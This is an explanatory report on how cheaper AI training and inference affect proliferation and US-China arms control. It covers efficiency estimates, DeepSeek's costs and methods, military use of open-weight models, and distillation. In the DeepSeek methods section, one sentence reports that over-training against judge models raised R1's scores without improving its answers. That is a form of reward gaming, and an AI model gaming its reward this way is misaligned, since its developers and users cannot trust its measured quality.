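# How low-cost AI development affects proliferation and bilateral AI arms control

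## How AI capabilities get cheaper, and why that spreads them

The cost of building an AI system of a given ability falls every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Large language models of a given ability, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, have also become cheaper to train, though from a much higher starting price. As costs fall, smaller firms, more governments and eventually private groups can afford to develop abilities that only a handful of companies could before.

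Wider access to AI is good for most uses, but it is a problem for capabilities that governments may want to restrict, such as help with cyberattacks or the design of biological weapons. The United States and China lead in AI, but an agreement between them binds only those two countries. Its value depends on how many others can build the capabilities it limits, and how soon.

### Training a model and running it

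A language model consists mostly of numbers, often hundreds of billions, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers. A computer feeds the model text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. Further training, called post-training, uses worked examples, human ratings or problems with checkable answers to make the model useful. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task.

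Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Training an AI model takes far more hardware than running it (inference). According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing. The same model then runs on a cluster of only a few GPUs. The weights of the largest published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable disk.

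Much of the debate about controlling AI concerns this difference between training a model and copying it. A large training run needs a building full of chips and the electricity to power them, both of which outsiders can notice, while a copy of the weights needs neither. Nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that argues for international limits on AI, concludes that governments would find it much easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to contain the model afterwards.

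The asymmetry has limits, though. A few chips can serve only a few users, so a state that wants to run a million copies of a model at once still needs large data centres. Running the best models has also become more expensive, even as older abilities get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running frontier models on standard tests was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and did more reasoning before answering. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of reasoning puzzles.

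### Four terms from nuclear policy

The vocabulary for limiting dangerous technologies comes largely from nuclear weapons policy. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous or strategic capability to more actors, as when Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Nonproliferation means measures to keep a capability from actors who do not yet have it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for instance, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

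Arms control means agreed limits or rules between rivals who already have the capability. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range nuclear arsenals in the 1991 START treaty. Verification is how each party checks that the other keeps the agreement. Under START, this included sending inspectors to each other's missile bases. Barnett cites START as a precedent for AI because the two governments accepted intrusive monitoring despite deep mutual distrust.

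Falling AI development costs make both nonproliferation and bilateral arms control harder. Nonproliferation measures have to restrain a growing number of actors who can afford the capability. An arms control agreement can fail even if both parties fully comply, if a third party can reach the same capability on a small budget. Nuclear negotiators never had to deal with fissile material becoming several times cheaper each year.

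### Where the savings come from

Hardware is the slowest source of savings and the easiest to measure. The computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years, or increased roughly 1.4-fold a year.

Algorithmic progress is faster. The term refers to better methods that reach the same ability with less training compute. A new method that halves the compute needed for some ability has, in effect, doubled everyone's stock of chips, so researchers speak of "effective compute": actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Most estimates put this gain at several-fold a year. Anson Ho's 2026 essay, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, offers a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in the field.)

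Better training data accounts for much of that figure, perhaps most of it. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues this from experience, without detailed evidence, but Ho finds it plausible and adds a sanity check. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model came out almost six years apart. At 10-fold a year, V3 should use compute about a million times more efficiently than GPT-2, yet the two designs do not look that different. The training text changed a great deal over those years, as developers moved from raw web pages to filtered and often machine-written material aimed at the tasks they care about.

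Nobody has a reliable yearly figure for the gains from data alone. Ho and several co-authors attributed most of the total gain to more efficient use of data, but small changes to the statistical set-up sometimes reversed the result. The usual estimates of algorithmic progress therefore include data, as do the figures below. The mix still matters for proliferation, because private data collections are harder to obtain than published methods, which anyone can copy. Leading developers now spend billions of dollars on their data.

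The price of inference has fallen too. Gundlach and colleagues combined benchmark results with archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They attribute about 3-fold a year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and more competition between sellers. For a group that downloads a model someone else has trained, this decline matters more than the fall in training costs.

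### Why estimates run from 3-fold to 60-fold

Barnett gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year for algorithmic progress. Over three years, progress at the low rate would cut training costs by a factor of 27, and progress at the high rate would cut them by a factor of more than 200,000.

The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who looked at language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Epoch AI now reports the estimate's 95% interval as 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The high figure comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher, also at MIRI, grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on a composite of ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least training compute to date, to measure how fast that minimum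 fell. The weighted average of these rates is 57-fold a year, rounded to 60, and the median is 16-fold.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first demonstrates it. Followers know the capability is achievable and can train on the outputs of the first model to have it. Pioneers have neither advantage, so progress at the frontier, meaning how much faster the leaders advance thanks to better methods, may well be slower. Catch-up is the right measure for proliferation. Scher's figures also include gains from post-training, which the 2024 study left out.

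The estimates are also very noisy. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so each trend line rests on a handful of models, and Scher's individual lines range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. One critic suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, were driving the result. When Scher excluded them, the average dropped from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated catch-up. Newer models may do well on benchmarks partly because their developers trained them for those tests. Reasoning models also shift some of the compute from training to inference, which makes their training look more efficient. Scher's own guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

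More elaborate statistical methods also have problems. One of Ho's papers assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one date, which is false. A critic showed that this error could have inflated the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had improved the efficiency of pre-training 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They retrained small models with key innovations removed one at a time, added the gains reported in the literature for other innovations, and could account for less than 100-fold. Much of the missing gain appears only at large scale, which bears directly on who benefits. The clearest case is the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. They found that the transformer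 was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one.

A 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year, and a 100-fold gain is only 1.5-fold a year. If the pattern holds, an actor with a small budget gains much less from the same published methods than a company with a huge one. But the experiments were tiny by current standards, and their results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of real training runs. Overall, 3-fold a year looks like a cautious assumption for catch-up, and 10-fold a reasonable central one. The higher figures depend heavily on a few models.

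### The model of Pilz, Heim and Brown

Pilz and colleagues turned these trends into a simple model of who gets which abilities when. Hardware converts an investment of *i* dollars into a compute budget, *b* = *h*(*i*), and algorithms convert that budget into performance, *p* = *a*(*b*). Performance is therefore *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)), which depends only on money and the date. Both *h* and *a* improve with time, so the same investment buys more performance next year than it does now.

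AI performance rises with investment, and efficiency gains shift that whole curve upward. The access effect is that a given level of performance now requires less investment, so more actors can afford it. The same shift also means that a given investment yields higher performance, for the biggest spender as much as for anyone else, which is the performance effect. Because both effects come from one shift, efficiency gains cannot help followers without also helping leaders.

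The paper then adds three actors with constant budgets: a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. A hypothetical "Capability X" appears once performance reaches a certain threshold. At first nobody can reach it. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor is well past that threshold and may have found a "Capability Y". New capabilities, including dangerous ones, appear first among those who spend the most and reach everyone else after a delay.

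Suppose training a model with a certain ability costs $100 million today, about what GPT-4 reportedly cost. If progress cuts that cost 3-fold each year, the same ability would cost 81 (3⁴) times less after four years, or about $1.2 million. If progress cuts it 10-fold each year, the ability would cost $10,000. A leader who still spent $100 million would get 81 times as much effective compute as today in the first case and 10,000 times as much in the second. The table shows how long actors with smaller budgets would have to wait for this ability.

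| Budget for training compute | Wait at 3-fold a year | Wait at 10-fold a year | Wait at 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| $100,000 | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |
| $10,000 | 8.4 years | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |

These estimates leave out falling hardware prices. If the computing power a dollar buys grew 1.4-fold a year, the $1.2 million would fall to about $320,000. The estimates also leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, which would raise the total. Large training runs are hard to engineer, so money for chips is not enough to produce a good model.

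The model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone shares equally in new methods, and that actors can use only what they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption in turn. Budgets have grown. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. Developers also keep some new methods to themselves. OpenAI described GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Growing budgets and secrecy both widen the leaders' advantage. Relaxing the third assumption narrows it, because when a developer publishes a model's weights or a spy steals them, the recipient skips the wait shown in the table.

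The leaders' advantage can also shrink because some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer has little to gain by spending more on that task. But in competitive fields such as financial trading, a developer with a slight advantage can take most of the profits. Some dangerous tools may never need a large budget. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

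Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the few largest investors addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". Governments have that long to build defences. The researchers are less hopeful about a collective pause in development, which they think would probably work only while few actors have the capability in question.

### Whether cheap models catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) disputes the idea that leaders keep their advantage. It compares a leader with a "meek" developer who never spends more than $1,000 on training compute. Both start with the same budget and benefit each year from cheaper hardware (1.4-fold) and better algorithms (2.8-fold), but the leader also multiplies its investment by 3.57 every year.

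They measure performance by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, so that lower is better. Loss falls with effective compute *C* according to an empirical rule:

loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute removes. The small exponent means that doubling compute takes away only about a tenth of whatever loss remains above the floor. Write *s* for the yearly growth that both developers share (1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92) and *C*₀ for the starting compute. After *t* years the gap between them is

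gap = 1070 × (*s*^*t* × *C*₀)^(−0.155) − 1070 × ((3.57*s*)^*t* × *C*₀)^(−0.155)

Each term shrinks towards zero, but the leader's shrinks sooner, so the gap opens and then closes. With these parameters, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to about 0.09 after ten, by which time the leader is outspending the meek developer by more than 300,000 to one. The timing is sensitive to the exponent. With an older estimate of the exponent, the gap peaks at about ten years.

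If this is right, rules aimed at the biggest spenders will work only for a limited time. A 2026 brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy says that restricting compute may not be enough, and that governments may also have to regulate data, algorithms and new research.

The evidence so far is limited. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best in a fixed price band for inference, they saw rapid convergence. When they used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, and they call the data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for newer methods, because their rule describes models that imitate a fixed body of human text, and a model that learns by trial and error or from data generated for training has no such obvious floor to approach.

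A larger difficulty is choosing what to measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, proves that any measure with an upper limit must eventually show convergence. On a test scored from 0 to 100, for example, all scores eventually approach 100. If a measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows very slowly. Many measures people care about grow faster than that.

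The paper illustrates this with two software engineers. One gives an AI agent tasks of a few hours and checks the results, and will see less and less difference between cheap and expensive models because success rates cannot exceed 100%. The other wants the longest task an agent can finish with tolerable reliability, and will keep seeing the expensive models pull ahead. Even on a single test, the gap between models can shrink when measured by the percentage of correct answers but not when measured by the number of nines in their reliability, as in 99.9% or 99.99%.

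Dangerous abilities probably also divide into those with a natural limit and those that depend on outdoing an opponent. Once a model can guide a novice through a known laboratory procedure well enough, a better model adds little, and the ability will reach cheap models. But when an attacker tries to break into a network that its owner defends with AI, the richer side may stay ahead for as long as it keeps spending. A government that wants to know which abilities will spread therefore has to assess each one separately.

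### Whether efficiency lowers spending

This assumes that leaders will keep spending. When DeepSeek showed in early 2025 that it could train a strong model with comparatively little compute, some commentators predicted that AI companies would need fewer chips. An essay from Epoch AI argued that efficiency would instead increase total spending.

The essay gives two reasons. Better methods raise the expected payoff of a very large training run (the performance effect). They also make AI services cheaper, and buyers may then use so much more AI, for instance in place of human labour, that their total spending on it rises. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily buyers switch towards something when its relative price falls. As AI gets cheaper, it takes a larger share of all spending if this elasticity is above one and a smaller share if it is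 below one.

The history of computers supports either outcome. Computing got cheaper for decades while its share of the economy rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. The share then declined, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer already had one. The essay predicts that AI will avoid a similar decline if it can automate a large part of human work, but acknowledges that spending would fall if progress stalled at the level of chatbots.

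Its main evidence is that investment in AI compute grew more than a thousandfold during years of rapid algorithmic progress. This rules out the claim that efficiency gains must reduce spending, but it cannot show that they caused the increase, since investors had other reasons to spend more.

The trend has continued. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to a November 2026 entry by Josh You in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Demand has also grown. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Demand shows no sign yet of the saturation that ended the computer boom.

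### Evidence that would separate these views

All three accounts include the access effect, in which an ability of fixed difficulty gets cheaper until small actors can afford it, whatever the leaders do. They differ on what the leaders will have by then. If Pilz and colleagues are right, the leaders will have something better, which they might use for defence, whereas the meek models argument implies that they may have almost nothing better. Epoch AI's essay is about how much the leaders will spend, which could rise sharply even as the advantage it buys shrinks.

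The most useful evidence would be a comparison, over several years, of the best model trained on a fixed small budget with the frontier, using measures without a ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete. A narrowing gap would support the meek models argument, and a widening one would support Pilz and colleagues. Convergence on percentage scores is weak evidence because those scores are capped at 100%, so they have to converge eventually.

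The capability lag, the time a follower takes to match a leader, is fairly easy to observe but also easy to misread. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the leaders in cyber abilities by six to seven months. If the leaders are speeding up, the gap in performance can grow even while the lag stays the same. Followers' budgets also grow, and many followers train on leaders' outputs, so a short lag does not show what a poor and isolated developer could achieve.

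The test for spending is whether leaders keep increasing their compute budgets as methods improve. If budgets levelled off while efficiency kept rising and money was still available, that would suggest extra compute no longer produced abilities worth the cost. The experiments on algorithmic progress also need to be repeated at much larger scale. If the big gains appear only in big training runs, small actors will have to wait longer than the table suggests, unless someone gives them the model weights.

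## What DeepSeek's low training cost showed

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it published V3, a language model that performed almost as well as the best American models from mid-2024, and put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. A month later it released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length before answering. Investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips, and shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell by about 17%. The $5.576 million is a reasonable estimate of the cost of one training run, but DeepSeek had to spend much more before it could train the model in a single run.

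### What the $5.576 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and it assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China under US export rules, with the same computing power but slower links between chips.

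Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU hours, or just under two months on the whole cluster. Extending the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours. Post-training took 5,000 hours, worth about $10,000.

DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so the $2 hourly rate is a notional rent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for such chips, which would put the cost of the run between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. The number of hours is plausible, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model of V3's size and arrives at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 2.5 million GPU-hours. That FLOP count is less than a third of the 10²⁵ that GPT-4 passed in 2023.

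The figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek states in its report, and it also excludes salaries and hardware purchases. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. It puts the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. If the chip estimate is right, DeepSeek trained V3 on about 4% of the available chips. High-Flyer also used the chips for trading, and DeepSeek used them for other research and to serve customers, so the $1.6 billion is far more than V3 cost.

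Companies that have disclosed more give a better guide to the cost of development. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with total spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. If DeepSeek's share fell in the same range, the research compute behind V3 and R1 would have cost between $26 million and $61 million. This rough estimate relies on data from three companies and still excludes staff costs.

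For proliferation, the lower figure may matter more. DeepSeek paid for its failed experiments, but a follower who reads what worked can skip many of them. Denain and Wu reason that followers should therefore devote a larger share of their compute to final runs. Z.ai does not fit that prediction, while MiniMax does, though its share drops to about 12% if its video models are not counted as final runs. Nobody has yet shown how much experimentation a follower can avoid.

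### The extra cost of R1

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 until September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The supplement lists a cost of $294,000, again at $2 per GPU-hour. That total includes R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor that took 101,000 GPU-hours on 512 H800s. R1 itself took 41,000 GPU-hours, and producing example answers for it took 5,000. The total excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips.

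The $294,000 covers only the last stage of training. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that it comes on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Some press reports nevertheless compared the $294,000 with the cost of entire American models. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* compared it with the "much more" than $100 million that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had spent training its foundation models.

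In January 2025, Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was withholding R1's compute figure because publishing it would reveal a much larger stock of chips. The figure DeepSeek later published for R1 is about 5% of V3's GPU-hours. This weakens the suspicion but does not refute it, because outsiders cannot check the figure and it excludes failed attempts.

### Where the savings came from

V3 processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through nearly all the weights. V3 is instead a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, which takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic that using all of them would take.

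A router tends to favour a few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained and their chips idle. Earlier designs penalised imbalance during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable bonus to each expert's score. After every training step, the bonus goes down a little if the expert received too many tokens and up if it received too few. The bonus affects only which experts the router picks, not how much their outputs count.

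Compressed attention memory mainly saves money when the model runs. A model uses all the earlier tokens to produce each new one. It stores sets of numbers for each earlier token, known as keys and values, to avoid recalculating them. In a long conversation, these take up much of a chip's memory. V3 instead stores a short compressed summary of each token. Patel and colleagues put the memory saving at about 93%, which lets each chip serve more users.

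Low-precision arithmetic lowers the cost of each operation. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers, but V3 uses 8-bit numbers for much of its arithmetic. This halves the data that chips have to store and move for those steps and lets them calculate faster. Rounding errors can build up, however, so DeepSeek kept higher precision for the most sensitive steps. DeepSeek says this was the first proof that the method works on an extremely large model. According to Patel and colleagues, leading American companies had trained this way for some time. Both claims could be true, since those companies publish little about their methods.

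R1's main method was reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which a model learns by trial and error from problems that a computer can mark. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A program checks them, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. Each answer then gets a score relative to its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

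Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the reasoning in the right answers more likely and that in the wrong ones less likely. On problems from a US mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although this stage of training included no worked examples of reasoning.

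The method needs few human annotators and, for these problems, no second model to judge the answers. But it needs a strong base model, because if all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them. It works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. For writing and general conversation, DeepSeek still used judge models, and it found that too much training against them raised R1's scores without improving its answers.

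DeepSeek published all four methods, the weights of V3 and R1, and six smaller models it had trained on R1's outputs. By September 2025, R1 had 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Scientific American. DeepSeek did not release its training data and described it only in outline. Publication probably helped the leading AI companies too, since Patel and colleagues expected Western companies to copy any improvement almost immediately.

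### The argument over what V3 proved

Many commentators concluded that frontier AI no longer needed massive compute and that American companies were wasting money. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* still made this case when R1's training cost came out.

In the January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training a comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 9 to 12 months before the essay and 7 to 10 months before V3. Amodei estimated that the cost of a given ability falls about 4-fold a year, so an equally good model should have been 3 to 4 times cheaper to train by the time of the essay. Amodei also judged V3 to be somewhat weaker than Sonnet, by an amount worth a factor of two in compute, so a training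 cost about 8 times lower than Sonnet's would have been normal.

If Sonnet cost between $20 million and $50 million, V3's training run was about 4 to 9 times cheaper, which is close to the trend. This argument depends on the judgement that V3 was weaker, and the results of DeepSeek's own tests were mixed. V3 solved 42% of a set of real software problems, compared with Sonnet's 51%, but 39% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with Sonnet's 16%. Without the factor of two, V3 could have been as much as a year ahead of a 4-fold-a-year trend. With or without that factor, V3 was close to a trend of 10-fold a year, the central estimate for catch-up progress.

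Amodei has an interest in the matter because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and the essay's purpose was to defend US chip export controls. Amodei also accepted DeepSeek's training cost on trust, noting that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the amount of text it trained on. Still, V3's cost is close to the trend on most of these assumptions. Amodei thought the new development was that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

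### DeepSeek's costs after R1

DeepSeek has increased its training compute, which suggests that frontier ability still depends on it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, uses 49 billion of them for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, up from 14.8 trillion for V3. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3's. At V3's cost per operation, this would come to about $16 million.

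DeepSeek also needed much more money. In June 2026 it took outside investment for the first time, raising about $7.4 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). Anthropic now spends more than $7.4 billion on computing in a single quarter. Amodei's prediction that companies would put their savings into larger models has held up well.

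Another of Amodei's predictions has fared worse. He thought that several companies could produce good reasoning models only because the method was new, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending on the method grew. Patel and colleagues likewise expected followers to take longer to catch up. But DeepSeek's own estimate, based on standard benchmarks, puts V4-Pro only three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning, though the company acknowledges larger gaps in general knowledge. DeepSeek also rates two other Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1, as equal to V4-Pro in agent tasks.

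These companies stay close to the leaders with far less compute. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. So both camps in 2025 were partly wrong. Being first still takes an enormous budget, but following a few months later costs much less, at least for companies with skilled staff and good data. Some of the followers may also have trained on the leaders' outputs.

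Running costs have also fallen further. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the attention memory that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed. In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash at an off-peak price of $0.60 per million tokens of output (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). The launch benchmarks put it ahead of some leading American models, but early outside evidence suggested better value for money rather than a clear lead in ability.

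Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, it does not control who offers the models. In October 2026, the price-tracking site ModelIndex.ai listed 22 providers of a single version of V4-Pro (*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 API Pricing & Speed*, 2026).

### Who has trained strong models since

So far, low costs have brought more Chinese and American companies into AI development, but few new countries. Every rival that DeepSeek names in its summary of V4's results comes from China or the United States. DeepSeek chose those comparisons, so they don't cover every developer. They leave out France's Mistral, for example, though Mistral was already publishing models before V3.

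*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, includes figures on training effort that help explain the pattern. The table below converts them to dollars at DeepSeek's chip rental price of $2 an hour. The dollar figures are rough because newer chips cost more to rent, and they cover only final training.

| Model | Developer | Starting point | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
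| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | From scratch | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, United States | From scratch | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| Apertus-70B | Public institutions, Switzerland | From scratch | 6 million | $12 million |
| Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B | AI Singapore | Meta's Llama | 76,000 | $150,000 |
| Gemma-SEA-LION-9B | AI Singapore | Google's Gemma | 1,350 | $2,700 |

Switzerland is a real new entrant. Its Apertus model used more than twice as many GPU-hours as V3, on newer chips, but is much weaker. Part of the reason is that Apertus is not a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses all 70 billion weights for every token. Its developers also chose to train only on openly available data. Almost any government could afford a run like V3's, so a shortage of engineers, data and experience probably holds back more countries than the price of the final run.

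Singapore further trained American open-weight models on Southeast Asian languages, at a small fraction of the cost of building a new model. Most governments that want a capable model in their own language have little reason to do anything else. The case for building a national model from scratch weakens as open models get better and cheaper.

The access effect still continues. Even if training costs fall only 3-fold a year, training a model as capable as V3 should cost about $620,000 at the end of 2026. But anyone who wants V3's abilities can already download the model for free.

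This is partly good news for an agreement between the United States and China. Nearly all developers close to the frontier are still in those two countries, so the two governments could in principle restrain most sources of new models. But neither government can restrain people who already have copies of published weights, wherever they live.

### Military use of open models

Open-weight models suit armed forces because they can run on an army's own isolated computers, where no foreign company can monitor their use or cut it off. Licences do little to prevent military use. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers had built a military intelligence tool, ChatBIT, on one of them. Some of the researchers worked at the Academy of Military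 Science, the Chinese army's leading research body.

ChatBIT's development is well documented because its makers described it in a paper. They did not say whether any unit had put it into service. A few days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors.

The best public evidence about military use of DeepSeek's models comes from Chinese military procurement. In October 2025, Reuters reported seeing about a dozen tenders from that year in which Chinese army bodies referred to DeepSeek. It also described a military vehicle from the state-owned arms maker Norinco that, according to the manufacturer, runs on DeepSeek's technology. Tenders are good evidence that the army wants such systems, but they do not establish that it has fielded them or that they work, and a manufacturer's publicity is weaker evidence than a tender.

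The claim that DeepSeek itself assists the Chinese military has less support. In June 2025 an anonymous senior US official told Reuters that the company had willingly helped China's military and intelligence operations. The official cited more than 150 references to DeepSeek in the procurement records of the army and the defence industry, a count that Reuters could not verify. Even if the count is correct, many of those references may not involve help from the company, since contractors can download and install its models without telling it.

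## Copying abilities from a stronger model by distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its abilities. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and DeepSeek did so openly when it trained six small models on R1's outputs. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model without permission, paying only for the queries and not for the research that the competitor funded.

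### How distillation works

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. They collect questions in the area where they want the student to improve and send them to the teacher. They save the teacher's answers, along with its step-by-step reasoning if the teacher's owner shows it, and remove duplicates and poor examples. Then they train the student to predict the saved text word by word, as in ordinary training. The student then tends to work through new problems much as the teacher does.

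Developers can also have the teacher mark the student's own attempts, so that training corrects the mistakes the student makes. In tests on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, a student trained this way scored 74.4% on AIME, a US mathematics competition, compared with 55.0% for one trained to copy finished answers. Marking the student's attempts took about a tenth of the compute of reinforcement learning.

The follower saves most by not having to search for good solutions. R1 had to find its solutions by trial and error, whereas a student model needs only one good solution per question and can learn from solutions it would never have found by itself.

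### The small-budget experiments of 2025

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to make an ordinary language model reason at length. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and used a Google Gemini model to generate reasoning and an answer for each. They then selected 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety. Training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

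That is just under 7 GPU-hours, or about $14 at $2 an hour, not counting the queries to Gemini, the filtering and the researchers' time. The table compares s1 with three other students from the same period. The other three costs are rough estimates that assume s1's training time per example.

| Model | Teacher | Examples | Training cost | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
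| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before distillation | None | None | None | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| Sky-T1 | Alibaba's QwQ | 17,000 | $240 | 43.3% | 56.8% |
| s1 | Google's Gemini | 1,000 | $14 | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek's R1 | 17,000 | $240 | 63.3% | 58.1% |
| Distilled R1 (32B) | DeepSeek's R1 | 800,000 | $11,000 | 72.6% | 62.1% |

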